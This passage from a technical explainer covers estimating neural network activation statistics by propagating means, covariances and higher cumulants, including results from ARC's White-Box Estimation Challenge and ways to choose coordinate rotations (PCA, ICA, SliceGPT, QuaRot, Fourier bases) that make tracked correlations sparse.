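Behind this is a symmetry of random weights. The probability of drawing a given row of independent Gaussian weights depends only on the row's length, so every rotated version of the row is equally likely. If R is a rotation, the layer's result Wh can also be written (WR⁻¹)(Rh), and WR⁻¹ is just as likely a weight matrix as W. The weights therefore give no reason to prefer one set of perpendicular axes for h over another. The matrix RW is equally likely too, so z = Wh has no preferred axes either, until the activation function singles out the neurons.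 (Once someone has drawn the weights, z does have a definite covariance matrix with its own special directions, but nobody could have named those directions in advance.)

A random layer therefore carries a trace forward reliably, whichever perpendicular axes we use. A power cumulant is specific to particular neurons, and the effect of the ReLU depends on that cumulant.

When Wu and colleagues removed both refinements, the error stopped shrinking with width. In the two simplest cases, K = 1 and K = 2, this is because the stripped-down algorithm makes errors that don't depend on width. With K = 1, it assumes a variance of 1 before each activation function. The true variance in the first layer is about 2, so it estimates an average output of 0.40 instead of about 0.56. With K = 2, it makes the 27% mistake described above. The squared error on networks with four hidden layers fell roughly as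 1/nᴷ with the refinements in place, but the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling once they were removed.

### How much better than sampling?

Running one input through a layer takes about n² multiplications. With N samples, the squared error divided by the variance of a single run is 1/N. Passing a covariance matrix through a layer takes about n³ multiplications, the same as running n samples. For the same amount of computation, this relative error is about 1/n for sampling and of order 1/n² for covariance propagation.

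Wu and colleagues prove a general version for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and they expect the proof to extend to functions like ReLU. Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². The basic algorithm matches that for any reasonable ε if K is chosen to suit ε. A factorized version returns the same answer as the basic algorithm but stores the highest-order table as products of smaller ones, which for K ≥ 3 cuts the storage from nᴷ numbers to nᴷ⁻¹. It takes time of order only n/ε², provided ε² is at most of order 1/n².

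The next experiments used ReLU networks of width 256, with about 17 billion samples per network as the reference. With two hidden layers, the factorized algorithms beat sampling at equal compute by a factor of around 1,000. With four layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the new algorithms often lose because nobody has seriously tried to make the code fast.

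The main weakness of tracking correlations is that the error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that it grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the error by 4 when K = 2 and by 16 when K = 4, while the sampling error, in the same units, would not grow. In narrow networks, tracking a higher order can make the estimate worse.

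The advantage over sampling is larger for rare events. The same researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeds 3, so that the average output becomes a small probability. Their K = 3 algorithm used about as much compute as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling for any probability much below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

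How far such advantages extend beyond random networks is partly a mathematical question, and recent results are mixed. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that for any computation on random inputs, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling. It had also hoped for an improvement over sampling by a logarithmic factor. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) found estimators with this improvement for several problems, including the covariance of the output of a chain of linear maps, even when an adversary picks the maps. But they also report a counterexample, which an internal OpenAI model found and proved, to the claim that this improvement is always possible. The counterexample does not refute the weaker conjecture that some estimator can at least match sampling.

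### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a public competition on the problem of depth with AIcrowd, a company that hosts contests. Contestants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of every neuron in the final layer. Sampling is allowed, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best possible algorithms would not sample at all.

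The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 layers. *Stage 3* of AIcrowd's instructions for contestants lists the typical squared error of three simple entries on its 100 public networks. Answering zero for every neuron gives about 0.83. Mean propagation, which ignores correlations between neurons, gives about 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, and covariance propagation gives about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. At this depth, tracking covariances between neurons removes about 95% of mean propagation's error.

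Phase 1 kept the width at 256 and raised the depth to 32. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. A comparison in the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* helps to explain this. It divides the squared error of an analytic method by that of plain sampling with matched compute, so ratios below 1 favour the analytic method. The figures are medians over many networks.

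| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

At width 256 and depth 32, the two methods perform equally well. Contestants then improved on plain sampling in several ways, which put sampling ahead.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, gathered these improvements from the contestants' own write-ups. One of them uses the fact that a ReLU network without biases scales with its input: doubling the input doubles every activation. One can therefore average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams went further and replaced random directions with a fixed, very even set. Team Puffi used 66,048 directions taken from 129 sets of perpendicular axes, arranged so that axes from different sets always cross at the same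 angle. In its tests, independent random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of a nearly identical arrangement with 128 sets.

Team Puffi's entry was also a hybrid. It calculated cumulants analytically as far as layer 9, where such calculations are still accurate, and compared the result with the sampled averages at that layer. The difference shows roughly how unrepresentative the sample is, so the program used it to correct the estimate for the final layer. This reduced the final squared error by 17.6% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks. The entry's score of 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ was among the best on the public networks for which anyone has published a method. (AIcrowd multiplies the squared error by the fraction of the compute budget used, or by 0.1 if that is larger. It reserved a fresh set of networks for the prize ranking.)

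The cumulant methods lost accuracy because small errors add up across layers. The original version of *A technique census of Phase 1* describes an analysis by the contestant hyojun_kwon, who found that an error in the estimated means passes through each layer at about its original size, while each of the 32 layers adds its own. The gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, so they helped little at that depth.

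Another contestant, trim_qewas, separated this problem from the question of what a covariance matrix can express by replacing quantities inside a running estimator with their true values. jamesrahenry reports that with the exact means and covariances at every layer, the estimator would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, about fifth place on the public board at the time. Adding each neuron's exact third and fourth cumulants improved the score to 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. So even at depth 32, pairwise correlations between neurons would have been enough for a very good entry, but they are hard to calculate accurately that far into the network.

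How one compresses the higher-order cumulants may also matter. Team Puffi built a purely analytic estimator that tracks third-order cumulants and reconstructs the fourth-order ones in each layer from at most four patterns. Its squared error at layer 32 was 77% lower than that of ordinary third-order tracking, and 48% lower than that of full fourth-order tracking, which takes around 200 times as much compute. Its error was still about eight times that of Team Puffi's sampling method.

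### Which third-order cumulants matter?

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, 1,024 neurons by 16 layers, to give cumulant methods a better chance. A detailed account comes from a contestant who stood at about tenth place on the public board in September, 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*. Here are the squared errors from three stages of the work, before any adjustment for compute:

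| What the estimator tracked | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Means and covariances | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The same, plus third-order cumulants | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The same, plus an approximation to part of the fourth order | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ |

Third-order cumulants reduced the error by a factor of almost 90. The fourth-order approximation took very little compute because it replaced the off-diagonal entries of a large matrix of fourth-order quantities with those of the covariance matrix, scaled by one number per layer. 504aldo puts the whole method about 200 times ahead of pure sampling after adjusting for compute. The leaders on the public board reached somewhat lower errors, 1.7 to 2.0 × 10⁻⁸, with less computation, but 504aldo could only guess how.

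At this width there are about 179 million distinct third-order cumulants. The ReLU step uses only about a million of them, κ(zᵢ, zᵢ, zᵢ) and κ(zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ), to update the means and covariances. When 504aldo kept only those and dropped every cumulant that involves three different neurons, the error rose 45-fold. The next layer's weights mix all the entries, so κ(zᵢ, zⱼ, zₗ) in one layer contributes to κ(zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ) in the next. Correcting covariance propagation with each neuron's own third and fourth cumulants did not help either, and left the error between 4 and 5 × 10⁻⁶.

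A short list of third-order entries is therefore hard to find in the neuron basis, even though the activation function needs so few of them at any one moment. Using the table's history did save work. Each ReLU layer adds its own third-order contribution, and later weights carry it forward, so the table is a sum with one compact term for each earlier layer. Old terms compress well. Those more than four layers old fit into a shared set of 384 directions, and those more than seven layers old into 224, with little loss of accuracy. But none of them can be left out, since keeping only the four most recent terms raised the error to about 10⁻⁶.

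These directions come from the weights and differ from layer to layer. They still have to be converted back to the neuron basis at every ReLU, which accounts for much of the remaining computation.

### What training changes

All of these networks had random weights. There is less evidence on trained networks, but some of it favours tracking pairs. Fischer and colleagues (2022) used much the same Hermite-based method as Wu and colleagues in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, mostly with means and covariances only. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they gave each digit its own mean and covariance matrix, so the inputs as a whole did not have to look Gaussian. They found that correlations up to second order captured most of the processing in the inner layers, while the input layer also used higher-order correlations in the images. They also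 trained small networks by gradient descent on the loss calculated by this method, without running the networks on individual images.

This result is encouraging, but the test is modest. A network classifies a digit correctly whenever the right output is the largest, so an estimate can be good enough for this task and still miss rare behaviour entirely.

Kuang and Lin's tests, in which diagonal fits understated the output's spread, also support keeping covariances between neurons. It is less clear whether their exact formula for those covariances is worth using. According to Wu and colleagues, the exact formula makes almost no difference in wide random networks, because the correlations between different neurons are so small that the first term of the series is enough. In a trained network, however, two neurons can be nearly copies of each other. The exact formula should help in that case,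 because their correlation is close to 1 and the first term alone would make their covariance about 27% too low, as it did for a single neuron's variance.

Training can make covariances large even between neurons that are not near-copies. Covariances between different neurons shrink like 1/√n only because products of random weights cancel. Training adjusts the weights together, so many neurons may respond to the same pattern in the input, and the products then add up. The same can happen to cumulants of three, four or more neurons. If it does, we have no general reason to expect the terms beyond order K to be small.

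Wu and colleagues saw a small example of this when they used their estimates for training. They trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, following the gradient of the calculated error instead of sampling inputs. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns.

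The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this limit, so it expects an estimator for trained networks to need "advice" about higher-order correlations. It regards random networks as the base case of something like a proof by induction. The inductive step would revise the advice at each weight update, and the center expects this step to be much harder.

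## Which rotation makes the tracked correlations sparse?

In the neuron basis, describing even a wide random network takes a long list of third-order cumulants. A rotation can shorten such a list, as it did for the two switches described along the wrong axes. Some methods for finding a suitable rotation use only covariances, some use higher-order cumulants, and some use what the network later does with the activations.

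### Principal components and whitening

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses a rotation using only the covariance matrix Σ. Every covariance matrix factors as Σ = PΛPᵀ, where P is a rotation and Λ is diagonal. The new coordinates Pᵀ(x − μ) have covariance matrix Λ, so only their variances are left to track. For an estimator that stops at order 2, this removes all the correlations within a layer, but the estimator has to store P.

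Higher orders are another matter. Take two independent sources s₁ and s₂, each with mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant 1, and suppose that a layer's activation is x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₂. The principal components are

p₁ = 0.851s₁ + 1.376s₂,  p₂ = −0.526s₁ + 0.325s₂.

The covariance of p₁ and p₂ is zero, but each contains both sources, and κ(p₁, p₂, p₂) is 0.38. No rotation of x can separate the sources, because s₁ enters along (1, 0) and s₂ along (1, 1), which are not perpendicular.

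Whitening removes that obstacle by dividing each principal component by its standard deviation (1.618 and 0.618 in the example):

w₁ = 0.526s₁ + 0.851s₂,  w₂ = −0.851s₁ + 0.526s₂.

Now w is a rotated copy of the sources s. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) explain in *Beyond independent component analysis* that this always happens when the sources are uncorrelated with variance 1. The matrix that takes s to w must then keep the covariance matrix equal to the identity, and only rotations and reflections do that.

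As with the two switches, covariances can't reveal which rotation it is, so in 256 dimensions all 32,640 angles are still free.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses higher-order cumulants to choose among those angles. A rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared third-order entries, so shrinking the cross-cumulants enlarges the diagonal entries. In the example, the sum is 2. Along the axes of w₁ and w₂, the diagonal entries are 0.76 and −0.47, and their squares make up 40% of the sum. Rotating the axes by 58 degrees recovers s₁ and s₂, and the squared diagonal entries then make up the whole sum.

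*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) is the classic treatment, and it derives search criteria of this kind from cumulants of increasing order. It also contains the result that makes the search meaningful. Suppose x = As, where A is invertible, the sources in s are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian. Then, without further assumptions about the sources, the distribution of x determines A except for the order and scale of its columns.

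Gaussians are an exception because of the same symmetry as in random weights. Rotating independent standard Gaussians gives independent standard Gaussians again, so no statistic of any order can identify the original axes. This ambiguity doesn't harm an estimator, because Gaussians have no cumulants above order 2 and every choice of axes within the Gaussian part therefore leaves equally little to track.

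The order of cumulant to use depends on whether the sources are skewed. Third-order cumulants are enough if at most one source has zero skewness. Symmetric sources have third cumulants of zero, so they require fourth-order cumulants.

If independent sources exist, the savings are large. Each entry of the order-k table for x is

κ(xₚ, …, xᵣ) = Σ (over sources j) Aₚⱼ ⋯ Aᵣⱼ κₖ(sⱼ),

where κₖ(sⱼ) is the source's own k-th cumulant. At width 256 that means storing the 65,536 numbers in A once and then 256 more per order, instead of 2.8 million at order 3 and 183 million at order 4.

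### When there are no independent sources

A trained network's activations may not be a linear mixture of independent sources, but an ICA program will return a set of axes anyway. Mesters and Zwiernik asked which conditions weaker than independence still make those axes unique.

One of their examples has sources that share a variance. Let εᵢ = τηᵢ, where the ηᵢ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and τ is a random positive number that scales all of them at once. (Stock returns behave a bit like this, since markets have calm and turbulent days.) The εᵢ are uncorrelated, but they tend to be large at the same time, and

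κ(ε₁, ε₁, ε₂, ε₂) = E[τ⁴] − E[τ²]² = Var(τ²).

If τ² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, this equals 0.25.

The third-order table is still diagonal, because E[εᵢεⱼεₗ] = E[τ³]E[ηᵢηⱼηₗ] is zero unless all three indices match. It can therefore fix the rotation as it does for independent sources. If the ηᵢ are symmetric, the third-order table is all zeros, but an entry of the fourth-order table can be non-zero only if each coordinate appears in it an even number of times. Mesters and Zwiernik prove that this pattern also fixes the rotation, up to the order and signs of the axes, under a further condition. In the simplest shared-variance model, the condition requires that no two of the ηᵢ have the same average fourth power.

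That pattern would be nearly as good as independence for an estimator. At width 256, it leaves at most 32,896 of the 183 million fourth-order entries, the same number as in a covariance matrix.

Ribot and colleagues showed that full independence can be weakened to pairwise mean independence, which means that knowing one coordinate never changes the average of another. Every cumulant of the form κ(yᵢ, yⱼ, …, yⱼ) with i ≠ j must then be zero, and except in special cases this still determines the axes. If the condition fails for even one ordered pair of coordinates, the cumulants at any one order generally no longer determine them. Their algorithm whitens the data, estimates the fourth-order cumulants, and searches for the rotation that minimizes the sum of squares of the entries κ(yᵢ, yⱼ, yⱼ, yⱼ) with i ≠ j. In their simulations, requiring full independence sometimes gave worse results than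 requiring only mean independence.

Even a unique rotation may not make the correlations sparse enough to be useful. At order 3 and width 256, pairwise mean independence sets 65,280 entries to zero and leaves the other 2,763,776 unconstrained, so nearly 98% of the table may still need tracking.

A compromise that tracks fewer cumulants is to look for independent groups of coordinates. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) studies when the mixing matrix can be recovered under this assumption. If 256 coordinates split into 64 independent groups of four, there are only 1,280 distinct third-order cumulants to track. Independence between groups does not determine the axes within a group, since rotating the coordinates within a group leaves it independent of the rest.

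### What a ReLU does to independent coordinates

Even perfect axes for one layer have to get through the activation function. Let y₁ and y₂ be independent fair coin flips, each +1 or −1, and suppose that two neurons receive

x₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/√2,  x₂ = (y₁ − y₂)/√2.

The first neuron's output h₁ = ReLU(x₁) is √2 if both coins are +1, and 0 otherwise. In terms of the coins,

h₁ = (√2/4)(1 + y₁ + y₂ + y₁y₂).

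After the rotation, a function of one neuron becomes a function of two coordinates, including their product. Suppose we approximate a neuron's ReLU by a polynomial. In the neuron basis, the square and cube of the neuron's value are each a single term. If the neuron mixes 256 rotated coordinates, the square expands into 32,896 distinct products and the cube into 2.8 million.

The ReLU also destroys the independence that made these coordinates attractive. Rotating the two outputs back gives

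u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = (1 + y₁)/2,  v = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = y₂(1 + y₁)/2.

When u is 0, v is also 0, and when u is 1, v is +1 or −1. Their covariance is zero, but κ(u, v, v) is 0.25, so coordinates that were independent before the ReLU have a third-order dependence after it. If the two neurons' inputs had been independent instead, their outputs would have been independent too, because the network applies the ReLU to each neuron separately.

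Choosing different axes after the ReLU does not help, because the pair (h₁, h₂) takes only three values, and two independent coordinates that each vary would need at least four.

An estimator would normally convert its tables back to the neuron basis at each activation function. If the rotated coordinates are independent, part of this conversion takes little computation, because each neuron's own k-th cumulant is a sum of only n terms, by the formula for mixtures of independent sources. The result is often small, too. If 256 coordinates, each with variance 1 and third cumulant 1, contribute equally with weights of 1/16, the neuron's third cumulant is 256 × (1/16)³ = 1/16, and the neuron looks almost Gaussian on its own. But the cross-cumulants between neurons make the table dense again, and after the ReLU they no longer follow from a short formula, so the estimator has to search for good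 axes again in the next layer.

### Axes chosen by what the next layer uses

Whitening leaves the rotation free, so one can also choose it based on the network's computation. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Local Interaction Basis*, hoping to find features that each interact with only a few features in the next layer.

Their construction starts at the final layer and works backwards. In each earlier layer, they compute principal components, drop directions with almost no variance, and whiten the rest. For each input, they then compute the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each feature in the next layer changes along each direction in the current layer. They stack these tables for all inputs and take the singular value decomposition, which gives new perpendicular axes along which the average of JᵀJ is diagonal. Finally, they drop the directions that hardly affect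 the next layer and scale each of the others by the size of its effect.

Like PCA, this method makes the covariance matrix of the activations diagonal, but it also diagonalizes a matrix that describes their effect on the next layer. It uses no cumulants above order 2. For a single input, it gives the sparsest possible interactions, but Bushnaq and colleagues had no proof that it does so for a whole dataset.

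They compared the method with PCA by deleting as many interactions between adjacent layers as possible while keeping each network's performance nearly unchanged. The networks were five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and two language models, GPT2-small and the much smaller TinyStories-1M.

On modular addition, the new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the other layer in only three. Over all five networks, PCA included a total of around 14 features in the middle layer that seemed to have no effect on the output, while the new basis included 3.

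The new basis succeeded most clearly on the image classifiers, where it always needed fewer interactions than PCA, and 25 between each pair of layers were enough to preserve accuracy. It also isolated a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, a distinction PCA spread over several directions. Replacing that direction's value in one network with the average for the correct category raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, so the direction probably represents that distinction.

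On GPT2-small, the researchers could delete 80 to 95% of the interactions in either basis, but this noticeably raised the model's loss. The new basis did slightly better in some layers, but the comparison was noisy, and its features were no easier to interpret. Its advantage over PCA was more consistent on TinyStories-1M. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed on language models because it allows no more features than dimensions.

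These tests give only indirect evidence about tracked correlations. They count how many features in one layer affect a feature in the next, while a cross-cumulant measures how features in the same layer vary together. Sparse interactions would reduce the computation needed for the next layer's cumulants, but many of those cumulants could still matter.

### Rotations that leave a transformer unchanged

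In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, some rotations cost nothing at all. Each block of a transformer reads from a shared vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. No activation function acts on the residual stream itself. The only non-linear step between the stream and a block is a normalisation, which in its simplest form (RMSNorm) divides the vector by its length. A rotation Q preserves length, so

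RMSNorm(xQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(x).

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) used this in *SliceGPT* to prove that one can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output. Every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by Q, and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ. This also works for models with LayerNorm, once its linear parts are moved into the neighbouring weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves the same fact to show that somebody could disguise a copied model this way without changing its outputs.

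SliceGPT rotates the residual stream to its principal components and deletes the smallest ones. On the language model LLAMA-2 70B, this removed up to 25% of the parameters while preserving 99% of the performance on a set of test tasks. Deleting directions would also shrink the cumulant tables at every order, although that is not the method's purpose.

Rotations can also help compression by spreading large values across many coordinates. Some coordinates of the residual stream occasionally take huge values, which makes it hard to store activations with only a few bits each. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the stream with a randomised Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. This turns a spike of 64 in one of 4,096 coordinates into a value of +1 or −1 in every coordinate. With this method, a version of LLAMA-2 70B with 4-bit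 weights and activations kept 99% of its performance on test tasks.

QuaRot's rotation makes single coordinates look more Gaussian, which is the wrong direction for tracking correlations. ICA does the opposite, choosing axes along which single coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible. Suppose one coordinate has a fourth cumulant of K, as a heavy-tailed coordinate would, and all other fourth-order entries are zero. After a Hadamard rotation in n dimensions, every entry of the fourth-order table has size K/n². The sum of squares is still K², but all but 1/n³ of it now belongs to cross-cumulants.

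In a transformer's feed-forward blocks, the weights before the activation function can't absorb a rotation of the function's output, so QuaRot applies an extra Hadamard transform each time the model runs. This takes about n log₂ n additions, or 49,152 for n = 4,096, compared with 16.8 million multiplications for a general rotation.

Later methods have mostly refined this idea. According to *DFRot* (2024), SpinQuant and OSTQuant improve results considerably by learning the rotation through optimisation instead of choosing it at random. *RSQ* (2025) also uses rotations to reduce outliers. All of these methods aim at compression, so their success is not evidence that the learned axes have few cross-cumulants.

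Individual coordinates of the stream stand out in trained transformers, even though any rotation of the stream gives an equivalent model. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) ruled out normalisation layers and rounding errors as causes and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each parameter separately. Plain gradient descent does not favour particular axes, because rotating the parameters, training, and rotating back gives the same network as training without the rotation. A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, reproduced the outlier coordinates in a model with only 12 million parameters. The outliers may therefore reflect the training algorithm more than anything the model has learned about language.

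The choice of axes also seems to vary from one training run to the next. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that separately trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an almost uniformly random rotation. The models ranged from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70m, a small language model. McCann fitted a single rotation to one batch of activations from a pair of models and could then transfer sparse-autoencoder dictionaries between them without retraining. If this holds for larger models, a good set of axes found in one model would be useful in another, but only after applying the rotation fitted between the two.

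### A working case: splitting off one direction

All of these methods choose a complete set of axes, but Wu and Hilton (2024) needed only one axis in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They wanted to estimate the probability that a small language model gives a particular token (a word or piece of a word) its highest score, when that probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

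Quadratic logit decomposition runs the model on n random inputs and records the last activation before the model computes its scores. It whitens these activations and splits each one into a component a along a chosen direction d and a component b perpendicular to d. Whitening guarantees that a and b are uncorrelated. The method assumes they are also independent, so it can combine the a from any input with the b from any other. With n = 65,536, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and the method estimates the target token's probability as the fraction of them that produce that token. Sorting the values of a lets the method count these without checking every pair.

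This is a very light use of the presumption of independence. The method assumes only that the single number a is independent of b, the other 511 dimensions of the 512-dimensional activation. It keeps each sampled b whole, so it makes no assumption about how those 511 dimensions depend on one another.

For d, Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest whitened activation that makes the model output the token. If the whitened activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely way for the token to appear. The choice matters because the method gains most when a and b contribute about equally to the rare event. Suppose a and b are each a single standard Gaussian and the event has a probability of one in a billion. The method needs about 32,000 samples if the event depends on a + b exceeding some threshold, about 100,000 if it depends on a + 2b, and about a billion, the same as ordinary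 sampling, if it depends on a alone.

Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They obtained the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion runs per case and allowed each method roughly 65,536 runs. The penalty for estimating q when the true probability is p is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table gives the average penalty after a simple curve fit that corrects each method's systematic errors.

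| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit to the token's score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling, in which such rare tokens almost never appear. The Gaussian fit models the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely, samples them more often, and corrects for the oversampling.

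Splitting off one direction clearly beat the Gaussian fit, but on average it did worse than both forms of importance sampling. The results varied a lot with the inputs. On the four-layer model, it reduced the penalty from 2.70 to 1.57 for English words but only from 2.48 to 2.43 for strings of hexadecimal digits. For Spanish text, it beat the random-walk method, with a penalty of 1.77 instead of 2.19.

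Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the hash as random would give a good estimate of that output's probability.

With many more samples, quadratic logit decomposition improved and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. An uneven split between a and b can't explain this, because enough samples would make up for it. Wu and Hilton therefore attribute the remaining error to dependence between a and b. Whitening had already removed every covariance between them, so this dependence does not show up in covariances. A different direction might have less of it, but the method also needs a direction that accounts for about half of the rare event,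 and no direction is guaranteed to do both.

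## Where has a change of coordinates made a trained network cheap to explain?

Nobody can write down a complete explanation of a language model, so we don't know how much a better set of axes would shorten it. Small networks trained on exact tasks are easier to study because we can often run them on every possible input. We can then compare the computation this takes with the computation needed for an argument that uses the network's structure.

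### Adding numbers around a circle

In addition modulo 59, the numbers run from 0 to 58 and then start again, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers on this task in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They fixed the attention so that each network averages what it has stored about the two inputs, a and b. The network then passes the average through 512 ReLU neurons and adds up their outputs to score the 59 possible answers.

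The neurons' activity is dense, with each neuron on for about half of all inputs, and many pairs of neurons are strongly correlated. The activity is much simpler to describe in Fourier coordinates, which represent a number by its position on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59, and its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely relies almost entirely on four frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22). For most neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance of the ReLU's input.

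Apart from its scale, that value is roughly

z = ½cos(wa + φ) + ½cos(wb + φ) = u cos φ − v sin φ,

where φ is a phase specific to the neuron, u = ½(cos wa + cos wb) and v = ½(sin wa + sin wb). So a whole group of neurons depends on just two numbers.

If we treat this formula as exact and all pairs (a, b) as equally likely, two neurons in the same group have correlation cos(φ − φ′), which is 0.87 if their phases differ by 30 degrees. With four groups of 128 neurons, there are 32,512 covariances within groups, and most are not zero. In Fourier coordinates, all the covariances and third-order cumulants are zero. At order 4, the only nonzero cross-cumulant for each frequency is κ(u, u, v, v) = −1/64. It is negative because u² + v² can't exceed 1, so a large u limits how large v can be. (The four frequencies are not independent, since a and b determine all of them, but with these particular frequencies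 the dependence only appears above order 4.) The Fourier description requires a phase and an amplitude for each neuron, or 1,024 numbers.

### What the neurons do with one frequency

Simple inputs don't yet explain what the ReLU does with them. Adding the two cosines with the identity cos A + cos B = 2cos((A − B)/2)cos((A + B)/2) gives

z = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The first factor is the same for every neuron in the group. The second contains half the angle of the sum a + b, but a good score for the answer c would be cos(w(a + b − c)), which uses the full angle, so the neurons have to double the angle. Earlier researchers ran the network on every input and confirmed that the neurons do this, but that check does not explain how.

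Yip and colleagues found the explanation in the output weights. A neuron with input phase φ contributes to the score of c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so its output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase. The phases are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. Summing over the neurons is then a way of approximating an integral, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle under a curve:

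∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. To check this, write θ for w(a + b)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)). Because ReLU(cos θ) is symmetric around zero, only the part with cos 2θ survives, and the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2 is ⅔. The shared factor cos(w(a − b)/2) just multiplies the result by its absolute value, since shifting θ by half a turn leaves cos 2θ unchanged.

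The score is highest when c is the correct answer, but one frequency alone would not be very reliable. At frequency 12, an answer that is wrong by 5 scores 99.4% of the maximum, because 12 × 5 = 60 is almost exactly one full turn. With all four frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores only 21%.

To test the explanation, Yip and colleagues used it to prove a bound on the error of the approximate integral. The curve has a slope of at most 2, so each rectangle's width and position limit its error. The bound covers all values of a, b and c at once. Computing it takes work proportional to the number of weights, whereas brute force repeats that work for every input. For the four frequencies, the proven bounds are 48 to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors, found by brute force, are only 3 to 5%. The proof therefore shows that the mechanism is real, but it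 overstates the error more than tenfold. Yip and colleagues could not find a computationally efficient way to account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles.

The picture also holds for most of the other networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron writes the same main frequency that it reads. These 100 networks have 358 main frequencies in total, and for 82% of those frequencies the actual errors were all below 10%.

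The input to most neurons includes a small component at twice the neuron's main frequency, and this component helps the network choose the right answer. The main term contains the shared factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some inputs, so the main term alone would barely separate the answers there. The smaller component adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b))cos(w(a + b − c)), which favours the right answer for exactly those inputs. This is why a formula without the shared factor fits the real scores better, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86 for the formula with it. An explanation that discarded the last few percent of each neuron's variance as noise would have left out this effect.

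### Rival descriptions of the same network

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Adding a number corresponds to rotating a circle, and adding two numbers corresponds to doing one rotation after the other. For other groups, matrices replace the rotations, and combining two operations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. This assignment of matrices to operations is called a representation, and representations that do not split into smaller ones take the place of frequencies.

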